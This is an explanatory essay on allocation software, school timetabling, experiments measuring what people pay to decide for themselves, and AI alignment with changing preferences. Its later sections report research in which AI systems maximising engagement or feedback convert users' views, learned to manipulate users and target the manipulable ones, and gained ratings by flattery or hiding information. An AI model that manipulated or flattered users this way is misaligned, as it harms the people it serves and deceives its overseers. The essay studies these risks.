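Settling for "good enough" also gave officials some freedom to be inefficient. They could choose a timetable that needed a few more buses without having to put their reasons into the objective, whereas software that maximised one score would have picked the timetable for them.

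### What the 2022 survey measured

The INFORMS press release *New Analytics Breakthrough Shows U.S. Schools Can Adopt Later Start Times* (2025) describes a survey of nearly 28,000 elementary school families and staff in which a majority approved of the changes. The abstract of *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision* gives a figure of about 27,000. But Patel (2023), in a student poster titled *Surprise?*, counts 6,304 responses, 531 of which left the satisfaction question blank. The larger figures may refer to people who received the survey. The response rate would then be about 23%, which is plausible because Patel's rates for individual schools range from under 10% to almost 50%. In that case, the reported majority would be based on about 5,800 answers.

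Average satisfaction was 3.26 on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 is neutral. It depended heavily on whether people got the start time they wanted.

| Start time received | Average satisfaction |
|---|---|
| First choice | 4.09 |
| Second choice | 2.73 |
| Third choice | 1.84 |

Patel reweighted the answers to match the district's pupils by race, language, special education and school, and the average changed by no more than 0.04. Reweighting can't correct the average if unhappy parents were more or less likely to reply than happy parents in the same group.

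The survey also left out the schools that the state law was about. The school district (SFUSD, 2022) invited families and staff from elementary and K–8 schools, but not from separate middle or high schools. The results therefore can't show whether the families of teenagers liked the later starts. They also don't measure agency, since parents may be pleased with a timetable they had no part in choosing.

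### Why one plan survived

San Francisco had several advantages besides the spreadsheet. The law barred its high schools from continuing to start early, so protesters couldn't hope to preserve the old timetable as Boston's had. The pandemic had also moved classes online in 2020–21, and Delarue describes the reopening as a chance to start with "a clean slate".

San Francisco's changes were probably gentler, too. In Boston, the median change would have been an hour and some schools would have started at 7:15, while no San Francisco school on the new timetable started before 7:50. Longer notice doesn't explain the difference, since San Francisco's families had about four months to prepare and Boston's would have had about nine.

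The researchers' accounts of Boston also differ. *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies* attributes the opposition to the size of the changes. Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin (2026), in *Let's Have a Conversation*, say that the plan failed because people felt excluded. A penalty for disruption might have saved the plan if the first account is right, but the second implies that the district needed a different process. Comparing Boston with San Francisco can't settle this because the cities differed in so many ways. The evidence better supports a smaller claim, that the spreadsheet helped San Francisco's officials find a timetable they were willing to adopt within a few months.

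Later evidence suggests that Boston gave up something worthwhile. *Breaking the Early Bell*, a working paper, estimates that California's law raised the share of students who sleep at least eight hours by 13%. It also gives suggestive evidence that teenagers played less sport and parents got to work later, so Boston's parents had reason to worry about their mornings.

### Whose choices counted

Drossman and colleagues write that San Francisco's tools let principals and parents explore the trade-offs along with administrators. Most other accounts describe policymakers and district leaders as the users, and Delarue himself said that the approach "gave policymakers real control over the process". This suggests that the method mainly preserved the agency of officials, and that a typical family had no more say over its start time than a family in Boston. Boston's families arguably had more influence,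 because they stopped the plan. But blocking it was their only effective power, and doing so kept the old inequalities in place.

Even the officials chose from a shortlist. Martin told MuckRock that an algorithm can't choose a policy but "will restrict your options to the good options". The San Francisco researchers narrowed more than a septillion timetables down to a few thousand, so their estimate of bus costs helped determine which ones officials saw. This is a mild form of the agenda control that worries Boudreaux, though officials could change the constraints and look again.

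Goodman proposes giving families a "due process tool" that would show how changing the time for one child or neighbourhood would affect everyone else. Families could use it to contest a decision, though they still couldn't set their own start times. *Optimization Meets Participation* describes a related method for drawing San Francisco's school zones. People state their goals and constraints, look at maps that satisfy them, and revise what they asked for. Somebody still has to combine the preferences of people who end up wanting different maps.

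AI could make such tools available to many more people. Drossman and colleagues replaced the spreadsheet with chat agents, language models with which people discuss what they want and which run the scheduling software for them. They tested the agents with other language models playing parents, principals and administrators, each with a hidden utility function that scored every timetable. Ten schools and three start times gave 59,049 possible timetables. Across nearly 3,500 conversations, the agents reached the best timetable for their simulated user 65% of the time, compared with 17% when limited to a single exchange.

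That is strong evidence that conversation is a good way to find out what someone already wants. But the simulated parents had complete preferences from the start, and a real parent may form hers while she looks at the options. The test can't show whether an agent would help her form them or talk her into a timetable that was easy to schedule.

### Voting for a rule

Another approach is to let people vote on how a system should allocate things. Koster and colleagues tested this in *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022). Many people played an online investment game for real money. Each player received a sum and decided whether to keep it or share it for collective benefit, and a rule determined how the shared revenue went back to the players. The researchers used reinforcement learning, which trains a system to raise a score, to find a rule that a majority would vote for.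 People then played under the AI's rule and under rules designed by humans, and the AI's rule won the vote.

The winning rule partly made up for unequal starting sums and penalised free riders, who benefit from the shared money without contributing. A rule can do both by paying people according to the fraction of their money they contribute. Suppose Omar contributes 2 of his 10 coins and Lena contributes both of her 2. They would get equal shares if payouts depended on the number of coins contributed, but Lena would get five-sixths if payouts depended on the fraction.

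This method has an advantage over Boston's because the players' votes determined what counted as success in the game, whereas Boston officials had to decide how much each aim mattered. Players could also choose to keep their money even when the rule made that a bad idea.

Voting for a rule is still different from choosing for oneself. Someone who votes against the winning rule has to live under it anyway, and her vote rarely changes the result. If 1,001 parents vote on a timetable and 1,000 of them toss a coin, the remaining parent has about a one in 40 chance of deciding the outcome, and far less if the others lean clearly one way. Maximising votes also does little to protect a minority, because a rule that benefits 60% of people at the expense of the rest can win.

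Pupils in the same class can't start at different hours, so a vote may be the most say each family can have over start times. The vote would need to cover the timetable itself as well as its aims, since Boston's committee approved the aims unanimously a day before families saw the times. But Ana can take flat B without making her neighbours live there, so a vote among them would only give them power over her home.

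## Experiments in which people pay to decide for themselves

If the housing office knew how much Ana valued having a say over her own flat, it could give that say a weight in its objective. Economists have tried to measure such values in the laboratory by looking for a *control premium*, the expected money a person gives up to make a decision herself. If people reliably pay one, the office could estimate the bonus c for letting Ana choose instead of guessing it.

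### Betting on one's own answer

Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014), in *The Control Premium*, asked people to choose between two bets. One paid out if they answered a quiz question correctly, and the other if a partner answered a different question correctly. Participants also estimated how likely each answer was to be right. Based on those estimates, they would have bet on themselves in 56.4% of the choices if they had cared only about expected money. They bet on themselves in 64.9%, and the average participant gave up 8% to 15% of her expected earnings from the bets.

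In the working paper of the same title, by Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2012), participants looked at each question for 15 seconds and stated the chances that they and their partner would answer correctly. Later they saw only pairs of those chances, and picked whether their own answer or their partner's would earn them $20 if correct. If Lena gives herself a 50% chance and her partner 55%, betting on herself lowers her expected earnings by 5% of $20, or $1.

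People made this sacrifice mainly when it was small. When the two chances were within ten percentage points of each other, they bet on themselves 65.8% of the time, though their beliefs justified doing so only 53.8% of the time. When the gap was over 20 points, almost everyone took the better bet. By the stricter of two counts, 45 of the 69 participants gave up no money either way, 18 gave up money for control, and six gave up money to avoid it.

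The 2012 version reports a smaller overall gap than the published article, 59.9% against 56.3%, in the three conditions where people stated the chances first. The figure was 64.9% in a fourth condition, where people saw the questions but never stated the chances. Overconfidence explained about two-thirds of the excess over 50% in the three main conditions, so later researchers worked hard to remove it.

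### Guessing against a computer

*The intrinsic value of choice* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot, 2017) tested whether people also pay for control when they can only lose. Fifty people repeatedly chose between two coloured shapes. In one block a correct choice won £10, and in the other a wrong choice lost £10. The results were random, so nobody could expect to be right more than half the time, and a guess was worth an average of £5 in the first block and −£5 in the second.

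After practising, participants could delegate each choice to an "advisor", a computer algorithm with a stated success rate and fee. Delegating was the better option in half of the trials, but people did it in only 29%. They kept the choice almost half the time when delegating was better, but delegated only about 5% of the time when it was worse.

On average, people were as likely to delegate a choice as to keep it only when the advisor would bring in £8.15, which is £3.15 more than their own guess was worth. For losses, this premium was £4.18. Participants believed they were right about 57% of the time, and allowing for this reduced the premiums to £2.50 for gains and £3.53 for losses. These premiums are large relative to the £10 prize, though people differed widely.

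Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues conclude that people knew they were paying to keep control, because participants' estimates of how often they had made the right decision about delegating were, on average, close to the truth. This is fairly weak evidence. Participants made the right decision about three-quarters of the time, and someone can know that she got a quarter wrong without knowing that nearly all her mistakes were decisions to keep control. Some may also have kept control because they doubted the advertised success rates, or found picking a shape less dull than watching a message that the advisor was choosing.

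### Removing beliefs from the measurement

Correcting for overconfidence only works if people report their beliefs accurately. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2013), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, found a method that works without asking people about their beliefs. They paired a "principal" with an "agent" on a project. Whoever had the right to decide chose one of two versions of the project and an effort level. More effort cost points but made success more likely. The principal started with this right and stated the lowest effort from the agent at which she would give it up. At that level, she must be indifferent between keeping the right and giving it up.

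In one of the games, a principal who decides well can expect 136 points. Suppose she will delegate only if the agent's effort gives the project at least a 60% chance of success. Delegating at that minimum would give her 190 points for a success and 100 for a failure, or 154 on average. If she is indifferent to risk, the right to decide is worth the difference, 18 points, to her.

Most people do care about risk, so the researchers added a second part. Each principal saw the lotteries that her own decisions had produced, with no mention of projects or agents, and stated the guaranteed payment each was worth to her. Principals valued the lotteries from delegating 16.7% more than those from keeping control, so they had required a better gamble before they would delegate. The difference was positive for 83% of the 69 principals, and it roughly doubled when the researchers doubled all the payoffs.

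But the principal's decision also affected the agent's earnings, so principals may have paid some of the 16.7% for power over somebody else, which is not what Ana wants when she asks to choose her own flat.

### Pricing a choice between equals

Freundt, Herz and Kopp, in *Choosing (not) to choose* (2026), removed the other person's earnings too. They first find two options that a person values equally, then measure what she will pay to choose between them. Since she values both equally, her only reason to pay is that she wants to make the choice herself.

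*Intrinsic Preferences for Autonomy* (Freundt, Herz and Kopp, 2023) gives the payoffs for an earlier version of the experiment, so we can follow a participant, here called Lena, through it.

1. Lottery A pays 1,600 points with a 75% chance and 600 otherwise, so it is worth 1,350 on average. Lottery B pays 600 or a larger prize, with equal chances. Over ten choices, a computer varies B's larger prize. Lena prefers A when the prize is 2,250 and B when it is 2,350, so the computer settles on 2,300.
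2. Lena now faces A and this version of B. Either she picks one, or a stranger picks for her. The computer varies the price of picking. She pays 60 points but refuses to pay 80, so her price is about 70.

A price of 70 points is 5.2% of what lottery A is worth on average. It was also the average price in the 2023 version, although the median was only 12. Some participants had a negative price, which means they would choose for themselves only if they received a bonus.

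The published article covers 1,422 people and puts the average price at 5.0% of the expected value.

| Price for choosing | Share of people | Average among them |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 53.8% | pay 14% to choose |
| Zero | 19.1% | – |
| Negative | 27.1% | pay 9% to have someone else choose |

The first step may miss the point where the lotteries are equal, so that choosing still has some practical use. Freundt and colleagues checked this with the 49% of participants whose choices were highly consistent. These participants' average price for choosing was 5.6%, while the remaining practical benefit was worth less than 1%.

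This is the cleanest of the measurements, but it may not work for flats. If Ana finds her two flats on a par, there may be no exact point at which they are equally good, which would leave the office without the equal pair it needs to start the second step. That would be a problem, because Chang thinks choices between options on a par are the ones people most need to make for themselves.

### When a power company turns off the air conditioning

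In *Taking a Load Off*, Korting (2019) studied control in a real allocation problem. Some power companies pay households for permission to switch off their air conditioners when electricity is short. Few sign up; a review of 32 such programmes found an average participation rate of 9.4%.

In Korting's example, an hour of cooling on a hot afternoon is worth $3 to a household and normally costs 75 cents. On one day in ten, electricity is short. Under one contract, the company then turns the air conditioner off. Under the other, it raises the price to $3.35, so the household turns the air conditioner off itself. The household is equally hot and pays the same under both contracts, but it makes the decision itself only under the second.

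Korting recreated this situation with word puzzles. Participants earned $1 for each word they found in 30 seconds, and could buy another 30 seconds. Sometimes they faced a known risk of losing the option to buy. She asked what fixed fee they would accept to avoid that risk, and compared it with the fee that someone indifferent to control would accept. For the air conditioner, that neutral fee would be about 98 cents, which is nine-tenths of 75 cents plus one-tenth of $3. Participants' fees were 9% to 32% above the neutral level, which would mean paying $1.06 to $1.29 for the hour.

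The premium rose almost in proportion to the stakes and to the chance of losing control. The outcome depended on chance and no person took the decision away, so distrust of a decision-maker can't explain the result. Outside the laboratory, surveys find that people distrust energy companies, and the low participation rate probably reflects both this distrust and the wish to decide for oneself.

### How much control is enough

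A small amount of control may satisfy people. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked people to forecast how high school students had ranked on a maths test, and paid them for accuracy. Participants could use their own forecasts or those of a statistical model, which they knew was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Only 32% chose the model when they had to take its forecasts unchanged, but 76% did when they could adjust each forecast by up to ten percentiles.

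A second experiment varied the size of the permitted adjustment.

| Largest adjustment allowed | Share who chose the model |
|---|---|
| None | 47% |
| 2 percentiles | 68% |
| 5 percentiles | 71% |
| 10 percentiles | 71% |

People who could adjust the model's forecasts by up to two percentiles moved them by only 1.3 on average. Participants who could adjust the forecasts made smaller errors and earned more than those who couldn't, because more of them relied on the model.

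That is useful for getting people to use accurate forecasts, but it should worry anyone who wants to protect agency. If tenants object to the office's software assigning their flats, for example, the office might win them over by letting them move the start of the lease by two days. This would satisfy their wish for control without giving them any more say over where they live.

### Whether people would pay to keep a decision from today's AI

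Who or what decides instead seems to matter. When Freundt and colleagues replaced the stranger with a coin toss, the average price participants put on choosing fell by half, though 46.7% still put a positive price on it. People are also often willing to take a computer's advice. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that people prefer an algorithm's judgement to another person's, but this preference weakens when the alternative is their own estimate.

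People still pay a premium to decide for themselves when the delegate is a machine. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues found a large premium with simple algorithms. But none of these experiments involved the AI assistants of 2025 and 2026, so they can't settle whether the premium persists with those assistants. Even the online experiments in the 2023 version of the two-step study took place in June 2021 and January 2022, before ChatGPT appeared. A modern assistant can explain its suggestions and take instructions, which might lower the premium, as adjustable forecasts did. It can also make far more of a person's decisions, and no experiment on a single pair of lotteries shows what people would pay to keep most of their choices.

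### Putting the price into the objective

The housing office could try these percentages as values of c. Its software still lets Ana choose only if c is more than three times the probability that she picks flat B. Trying them would give only a sense of scale, because the percentages measure slightly different things and applying any of them to housing is speculative.

| Experiment | Premium | c for a flat worth 10 | Ana may choose if her chance of picking B is below |
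|---|---|---|---|
| Freundt and colleagues | 5% | 0.5 | 17% |
| Owens and colleagues | 8–15% | 0.8–1.5 | 27–50% |
| Bartling and colleagues | 16.7% | 1.67 | 56% |
| Korting | 9–32% | 0.9–3.2 | 30%, or no limit at the top of the range |

With most of these values, Ana can choose as long as the software expects her to choose well. Including c is still better than leaving it out, which treats her wish to choose as worth nothing. A measured value also helps an office decide how much staff time to spend on showing people flats.

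People seem to value freedom for others as well. *Freedom counts* (Ferreira et al.) asked participants in several countries to compare sets of options as outside observers, and an overwhelming majority valued freedom itself. Most of them judged freedom by the number of options, so an objective built on their judgements would reward the office for adding even poor options to Ana's list, such as damp basements.

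Prices work best when people can refuse them. A power company can raise its discount until enough households sign up, and a household that cares a great deal about control can decline and keep its air conditioner on. The company can use the premium to decide how much to offer. In the housing office, the software would use the price to decide whether Ana gets a choice at all, without making her an offer that she could turn down.

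An average price also hides differences between individuals. If the office sets c at 0.5 for everybody, it will force a choice on the roughly one quarter of people who would pay to avoid one. Sunstein (2017), in *Requiring choice is a form of paternalism*, argues that overriding a person's wish not to choose is usually paternalistic too. He favours asking people to choose while letting them opt for a default, which the office can do without knowing anybody's price.

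Measuring how much each person would pay to decide would create a worse problem. If Omar would pay nothing to choose his flat, the software could override him for the smallest gain. But his claim to decide rests on respect for him as a competent adult, and it is no weaker because he rarely thinks about it. Similarly, people who would sell their vote for a pound still have the right to vote. A neighbour who wants to control other people's lives might pay more to choose Ana's flat than Ana would, but that wouldn't entitle the neighbour to choose it.

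The amount people will pay normally also depends on their wealth. Freundt and colleagues found that income barely predicted it, but their participants earned only about £2 from the decisions, so almost anyone could afford to give up 5% of that. Giving up 5% of a month's income for a say over one's home is much harder for a poor tenant than for a rich one. The office could instead ask tenants how much flat quality they would sacrifice, but it would still have to compare one tenant's answer with another's.

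Upbringing and custom probably matter more. Freundt and Herz, in *A Cross-Country Study of Preferences for Choice Autonomy* (2025), found that the preference for choosing differed starkly between nine countries and was stronger in people who valued self-reliance. In the 2023 sample, men would pay an average of 84 points to choose for themselves and women 58, although the difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers excluded people who chose inconsistently. An objective function that used such figures would give more choice to people who had learned to expect it.

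The software may also be able to change c, the value people place on deciding for themselves. Suppose it loses c points whenever it assigns a flat without asking. It can then raise its score by making people care less about choosing, for example with forms so tedious that tenants are glad to hand over the decision. If it instead gains c points whenever somebody chooses, it scores higher when tenants crave control over every detail. Both versions lead to the same decision about Ana today, because each compares c with the expected loss from her picking B, but they reward opposite changes in how much she cares about choosing in future.

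An office could remove this incentive by fixing c at the value it measured before it installed the software. The software would then gain nothing by changing how much Ana cares about choosing, but c would also stay the same if, for her own reasons, she came to care more.

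## A person who changes her mind: eight objectives and a legal right

Alice has health problems, so she asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and help her order fast food. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) use this example in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* to ask which preferences an AI system should serve when a person's preferences change.

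Ana's change of mind about her flat was simpler. When she picked B on Monday, she didn't tell the office what to do if she asked for A on Thursday, so it could switch her without going against anything she had said. Alice's first instruction was about her later requests, so the assistant has to disobey either that instruction or her later request.

In a second version of the story, developers have trained the assistant to maximise Alice's future satisfaction. During training it learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than constantly encouraging her to eat well. It therefore soothes her, and she keeps eating badly and is truly content. She later approves of what the assistant did, though it would have horrified her earlier self.

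### Making Bob easier to please

Ordinary reinforcement learning scores every step with one fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues instead use a family of reward functions, one for each "cognitive state" a person might be in. A cognitive state includes anything that affects her evaluations, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change the world, her cognitive state or both. The model therefore has two scores for the fast food, one from each Alice, and the designer has to decide which to use.

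The main example is Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his original views. The score he gives each step depends on his views at the time.

| | Bob with his original views | Bob as a conspiracy theorist |
|---|---|---|
| The system does nothing | 10 | −100 |
| The system shows him conspiracy theories | −100 | 100 |

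Suppose the system adds up Bob's satisfaction as he feels it at each step. The first conspiracy theory scores −100, because Bob still has his original views when he sees it. He then becomes a believer, and each later one scores 100. Over two steps, converting him scores 0 and leaving him alone scores 20. Over three steps the totals are 100 and 30, and over ten they are 800 and 100. A system that plans at least three steps ahead will therefore convert him.

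Carroll and colleagues point out that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning have nearly this objective, because their reward usually comes from clicks and other engagement by the user as he is at that moment. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) reports simulations in which language models trained to win positive feedback from users similarly learned to manipulate them. Even when only a very small minority of users could be manipulated, the models could learn to recognise them and behave well with everyone else.

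Defending the conversion on the grounds that Bob ends up more satisfied assumes that 100 points from the original Bob are worth the same as 100 from the converted Bob. If the original Bob could raise his objection to −1,000 to protect himself, the converted Bob could raise his approval in reply, and there would be no natural place to stop.

The objective can even override a preference that a person holds both before and after she changes. Suppose she scores inaction at 5 and an intervention at 0. The intervention changes her so that she scores everything 20 points higher, with inaction at 25 and the intervention at 20. She still prefers that the system do nothing. But over ten steps, never intervening totals 50, while intervening at every step except the last totals 185.

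### Locking in the first set of wishes

The obvious repair is to score everything by the wishes a person had at the start, as the housing office did when it fixed c before installing its software. This protects the original Bob, because the system can no longer raise its score by changing his opinions.

But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his wishes, it will keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he later drifts back to his earlier views by chance, it will convert him again, since it still serves the wishes it first learned. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". They also imagine a therapy chatbot that learns what a patient called Charlie wants while he still endorses unhealthy ways of thinking. The chatbot keeps encouraging those ways of thinking, even if he would have questioned them on his own. Asking Charlie again every few months may not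 help, because the chatbot's encouragement may have kept his answer the same.

An AI that scores outcomes by a person's initial wishes may still change those wishes, as shown by an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he becomes a poet, he will dislike the life. An assistant that maximises his initial wishes changes what he wants by making him a poet, then keeps him one, although he now scores every further step at −10.

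In Parfit's own version, he imagines having wanted as a young man to be a poet, whether or not he would still want it later. Most wishes are meant to count only if we still have them. If Lena asks for tinned fish next week and has gone off it by then, nobody wrongs her by leaving it out. But Alice meant her request to be refused fast food to hold even if she later changed her mind, so the assistant can't simply treat it as out of date.

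### Eight ways to decide whose wishes count

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, each of which uses a person's changing wishes differently.

| Objective | What the system maximises | Motive | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Her satisfaction at each moment, by her wishes at that moment | Whoever lives through a moment should judge it | It rewards making her easier to please, as with Bob |
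| Final reward | The whole period, by her wishes at the end | People often judge better in hindsight | It ignores her earlier objections, so converting Bob pays even over one step |
| Initial reward | The whole period, by her wishes at the start | The system can't gain by changing the wishes it uses for scoring | It locks wishes in, and can still change her, as with Derek |
| Natural-shifts reward | Each moment, by the wishes she would have had without the AI | People develop, and the score should keep up | It gives up on helping her develop further, and still makes Derek a poet |
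| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time reward, but only through actions that leave her wishes to develop as they would without the AI | This rules out influence altogether | It rules out good influence too, and often leaves only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The next step only, by her current wishes | A system that ignores the future can't plan to exploit a changed person | Some influence pays immediately, and the system is less capable |
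| Privileged reward | The whole period, by one set of wishes that the designer considers correct | Some wishes are better informed than others | Somebody has to pick the set, and serving it can still change her |
| ParetoUD | No single total; the system looks for a plan that none of her possible selves rates below inaction, and that it can't improve for one self without making it worse for another | No version of her should lose out | Often only inaction qualifies |

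Developers usually train language models by having people compare finished answers, which resembles the final-reward objective. Because people judge the answers after reading them, a model can get a higher rating by flattering them or hiding information.

A designer can write down each of the eight objectives. Carroll and colleagues prove that a designer can turn any rule for scoring whole histories into an ordinary reward function by including the history in the state. They also assume that the designer knows all of a person's reward functions and how they change. The remaining difficulty is deciding which of those reward functions should count.

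We can't settle that question from the scores alone. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She objects to nudges while she is tired, but when she has energy she wants them, even for times when she is tired. Carroll and colleagues give her the same scores as Bob, with nudges in place of conspiracy theories. Any objective that depends only on those scores must treat the two alike, yet many people would want the system to leave Bob alone and nudge Diana. A designer could add facts that distinguish the cases, such as whether the system told the truth, but would then have to decide which facts make influence legitimate. Nudging Diana is also debatable, since she may have good reason to want some peace.

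### Why planning further ahead makes influence pay

Converting Bob became worthwhile within only three steps. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with two possible sets of wishes, where the effects of actions are certain and the change from the first set to the second is irreversible. If the system plans far enough ahead, and can earn a higher long-run average real-time reward from the changed person than it ever could from the unchanged one, every plan that maximises its score changes her.

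This is because the system loses points once, when it changes the person, but benefits from the change indefinitely. If Alice gives her assistant 5 points a day now and would give it 6 after a change of outlook, and it loses 100 points by annoying her with the persuasion, it comes out ahead from day 101. If the gain is only a tenth of a point a day, it comes out ahead after 1,000 days. An assistant meant to serve her for decades could therefore gain from very small shifts in her character.

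Shorter planning doesn't reliably solve the problem. A recommender that plans only for immediate clicks will use misleading headlines because they attract clicks today, even though they lose readers' trust later. One that plans further ahead may avoid them, and YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid such clickbait. It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system plans. If a recommender picks each video for its predicted effect on the whole viewing session, and engineers keep retraining it on the results, it can end up behaving as if it had planned the entire session.

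### When only inaction is safe

Carroll and colleagues call a plan "unambiguously desirable" if every version of the person whom the system's behaviour could bring about rates it at least as highly as the system doing nothing. Under the ParetoUD objective, the system looks for the best plans that pass this test. The other seven objectives can all lead to results that some version of her considers worse than not having the system.

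The standard permits some influence. Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and an AI system could persuade Taylor to do either. Each future Taylor would prefer the career they ended up in, but the present Taylor and both future ones think staying undecided is worst, so the system may encourage either career. Carroll and colleagues use an arbitrary tie-break to choose between them. This protects all of Taylor's possible selves from harm, but it lets software make the kind of hard choice that Chang thinks people should make by committing to an option.

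Bob's original self objects to every conspiracy theory, so the only permitted plan is to do nothing. Diana's trainer must leave her on the couch for the same reason. The more a person's possible selves disagree, the less the system is allowed to do, and a person with one very cautious possible self may get hardly any help.

Inaction isn't always neutral, either. If doing nothing means not placing Alice's order, the assistant gives the first Alice what she asked for. A designer could try to avoid the problem with an objective that only keeps Alice's options open, without guessing what she wants, but that approach has its own difficulties.

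### Changes of mind, noise and lag

Since 2024, researchers have found that even recognising a change of mind is hard. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked 404 people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Participants judged 60 pairs in each of three to five sessions spread over up to two weeks, and six of the pairs appeared repeatedly. On average, people changed their answer to the same pair about 6–20% of the time, and more often when the choice was difficult. Some had begun to consider fewer facts about the patients, while others' answers seemed to vary at random, perhaps because they were tired or distracted.

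Keswani and colleagues think that AI should follow legitimate changes in people's moral views and ignore arbitrary ones, but choices alone often don't show which is which. Software that treats every reversal as a new conviction will follow people's lapses of attention, and averaging the reversals away will make it miss real changes. The distinction matters when a system learns a general policy for allocating kidneys, but Ana's claim to swap flats shouldn't depend on it, because she may ask to switch whether she has thought deeply about it or just slept badly.

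An assistant may also serve a person's old wishes by accident. *HorizonBench* (2026), a test of how well AI models follow users over months of conversation, found that current models can remember what a user said without working out what she prefers now. An assistant might keep answering her with questions because she once asked for that, even though she no longer wants it.

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, studied what could happen if such an assistant also influenced its user. In their mathematical model, circumstances change steadily and a person gradually adapts her values to them. Her assistant learns her values with a delay and pulls her back towards its outdated picture of her. In the long run, she trails behind her circumstances by

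(α + λ) / (λ × w)

steps' worth of change. Here α is the strength of the assistant's pull, λ is how fast it updates its picture and w is how fast she learns from her circumstances. With α and λ at 0.1 and w at 0.05, the default values in their simulations, she is 40 steps behind. With no pull she would be 20 behind, and with the pull but a λ of 0.5 she would be 24 behind. She might not notice, because the gap between her and her assistant doesn't depend on α. The assistant seems to suit her as well as ever while both of them fall further behind.

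This is a good account of how lock-in could happen without anyone intending it, but it rests on simulated people and on the strong assumption that one set of values fits the circumstances best. The model scores people by how close their values are to that set, so a woman who knowingly keeps her old values while the world changes counts as lagging, though she may be exercising her agency as much as anyone who adapts.

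Tomašev and colleagues also mention the philosopher Richard Pettigrew's proposal that a person should choose by a weighted combination of her past, present and future values. This is more flexible than serving only one of her selves. If software used this method, however, somebody would have to set the weights, and the system might still influence which future self's values are counted.

Another approach is to limit how a system may change people. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that the "unambiguously desirable" standard would often lead to inaction, and that AI will influence preferences whatever its designers do. They divide preferences into layers, from momentary wants through practical goals and identity to lasting values, so Alice's wish for fast food and her aim of getting healthier can both be real. Under their approach, a system should improve her well-being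 as best it can estimate it, but within limits, such as how much conflict it may create between these layers.

One of those limits is that the person she becomes must not be too dissatisfied with what happened. That allows for experiences that are unpleasant at the time but worthwhile later, such as learning an instrument. Bob's conversion would also satisfy it, because the converted Bob is delighted. Kanwal and Tran therefore rely heavily on their separate limits on manipulation and on distorting people's beliefs to rule out such cases, and somebody must decide how strict to make those limits. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025) raises the same problem in asking whether AI companions should cater to what users want now or challenge them for their long-term benefit.

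### A right to go back

Lawmakers have found a way to deal with many changes of mind without deciding whether a person's earlier or later self has the better judgement. Suppose Lena orders a violin from an online shop in the European Union. Under the 2011 Consumer Rights Directive, she generally has 14 days after delivery to withdraw from the purchase without giving a reason. If she does, the shop must refund the price and the standard delivery charge.

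This right is easy to describe as a game form, without assigning the violin a score. It also removes the need to tell a change of mind from noise, since she may return the violin whether she has lost interest in music or is in a bad mood.

The right would be less useful if it were hard to exercise. Since 19 June 2026, EU rules have required traders who sell through a website or app to provide a clearly labelled online withdrawal function for contracts that carry this right. The function must stay available throughout the withdrawal period, and the trader must acknowledge the withdrawal. Similarly, under Article 7(3) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can withdraw consent to the use of their personal data at any time, and it "shall be as easy to withdraw as to give consent." A company that collects consent with one click can't require people to withdraw it by letter.

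Both rights have limits. The 14-day right covers contracts made at a distance, such as online orders, and those made away from business premises, but not ordinary purchases in a shop. It exists partly because online customers can't inspect goods before they buy. It doesn't apply to goods made to a customer's specifications, food that spoils quickly, or hotel rooms and event tickets for particular dates. Customers can also lose the right for digital content once they have agreed to immediate access and acknowledged that they will lose it. Under the GDPR, withdrawing consent doesn't make earlier uses of the data unlawful, and it has no effect where an organisation relies on another legal basis, such as a legal obligation.

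Many of these exceptions cover purchases where cancelling would cost somebody else a lot. A hotel can't resell a room once the night has passed, for example, though a shop can usually resell a returned violin. Even ordinary returns cost money. Lena usually pays the return postage, and the shop may deduct something if she has used the violin more than was necessary to test it. The shop bears the remaining costs and probably passes some on to customers who never return anything.

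A housing office would lose more by copying the rule. If it kept a second flat empty for two weeks for each of 20 new tenants, it would lose 40 weeks of housing while other people waited. Letting tenants reapply without losing their place would waste less housing, but wouldn't guarantee Ana flat A. The clinic could also let Lena cancel on Thursday, but it might not find anyone else for Friday's appointment.

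A right to withdraw also doesn't help people who no longer want to use it. Once converted, Bob can cancel his subscription at any time, but he won't. An easy exit protects a person who has changed her mind, but stopping a system from changing it for her requires a separate rule against manipulation.

### People who want to be bound

A right to withdraw somewhat favours a person's later self, because it lets her undo what her earlier self did. EU consumers can't waive their 14-day right. That suits Lena, but Alice wanted her later requests to have no effect. Philosophers and lawyers call the kind of arrangement Alice wanted a Ulysses contract, after the hero who had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens' song without steering towards it, and who told them beforehand to ignore his pleas for release.

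The law permits some of these arrangements. In Britain, people who want to stop gambling can register with GAMSTOP, which blocks them from licensed gambling websites for a minimum period, such as six months, a year or five years. They can't cancel early. Dutch law lets psychiatric patients write a self-binding declaration that describes the circumstances in which they should be treated even if they refuse at the time.

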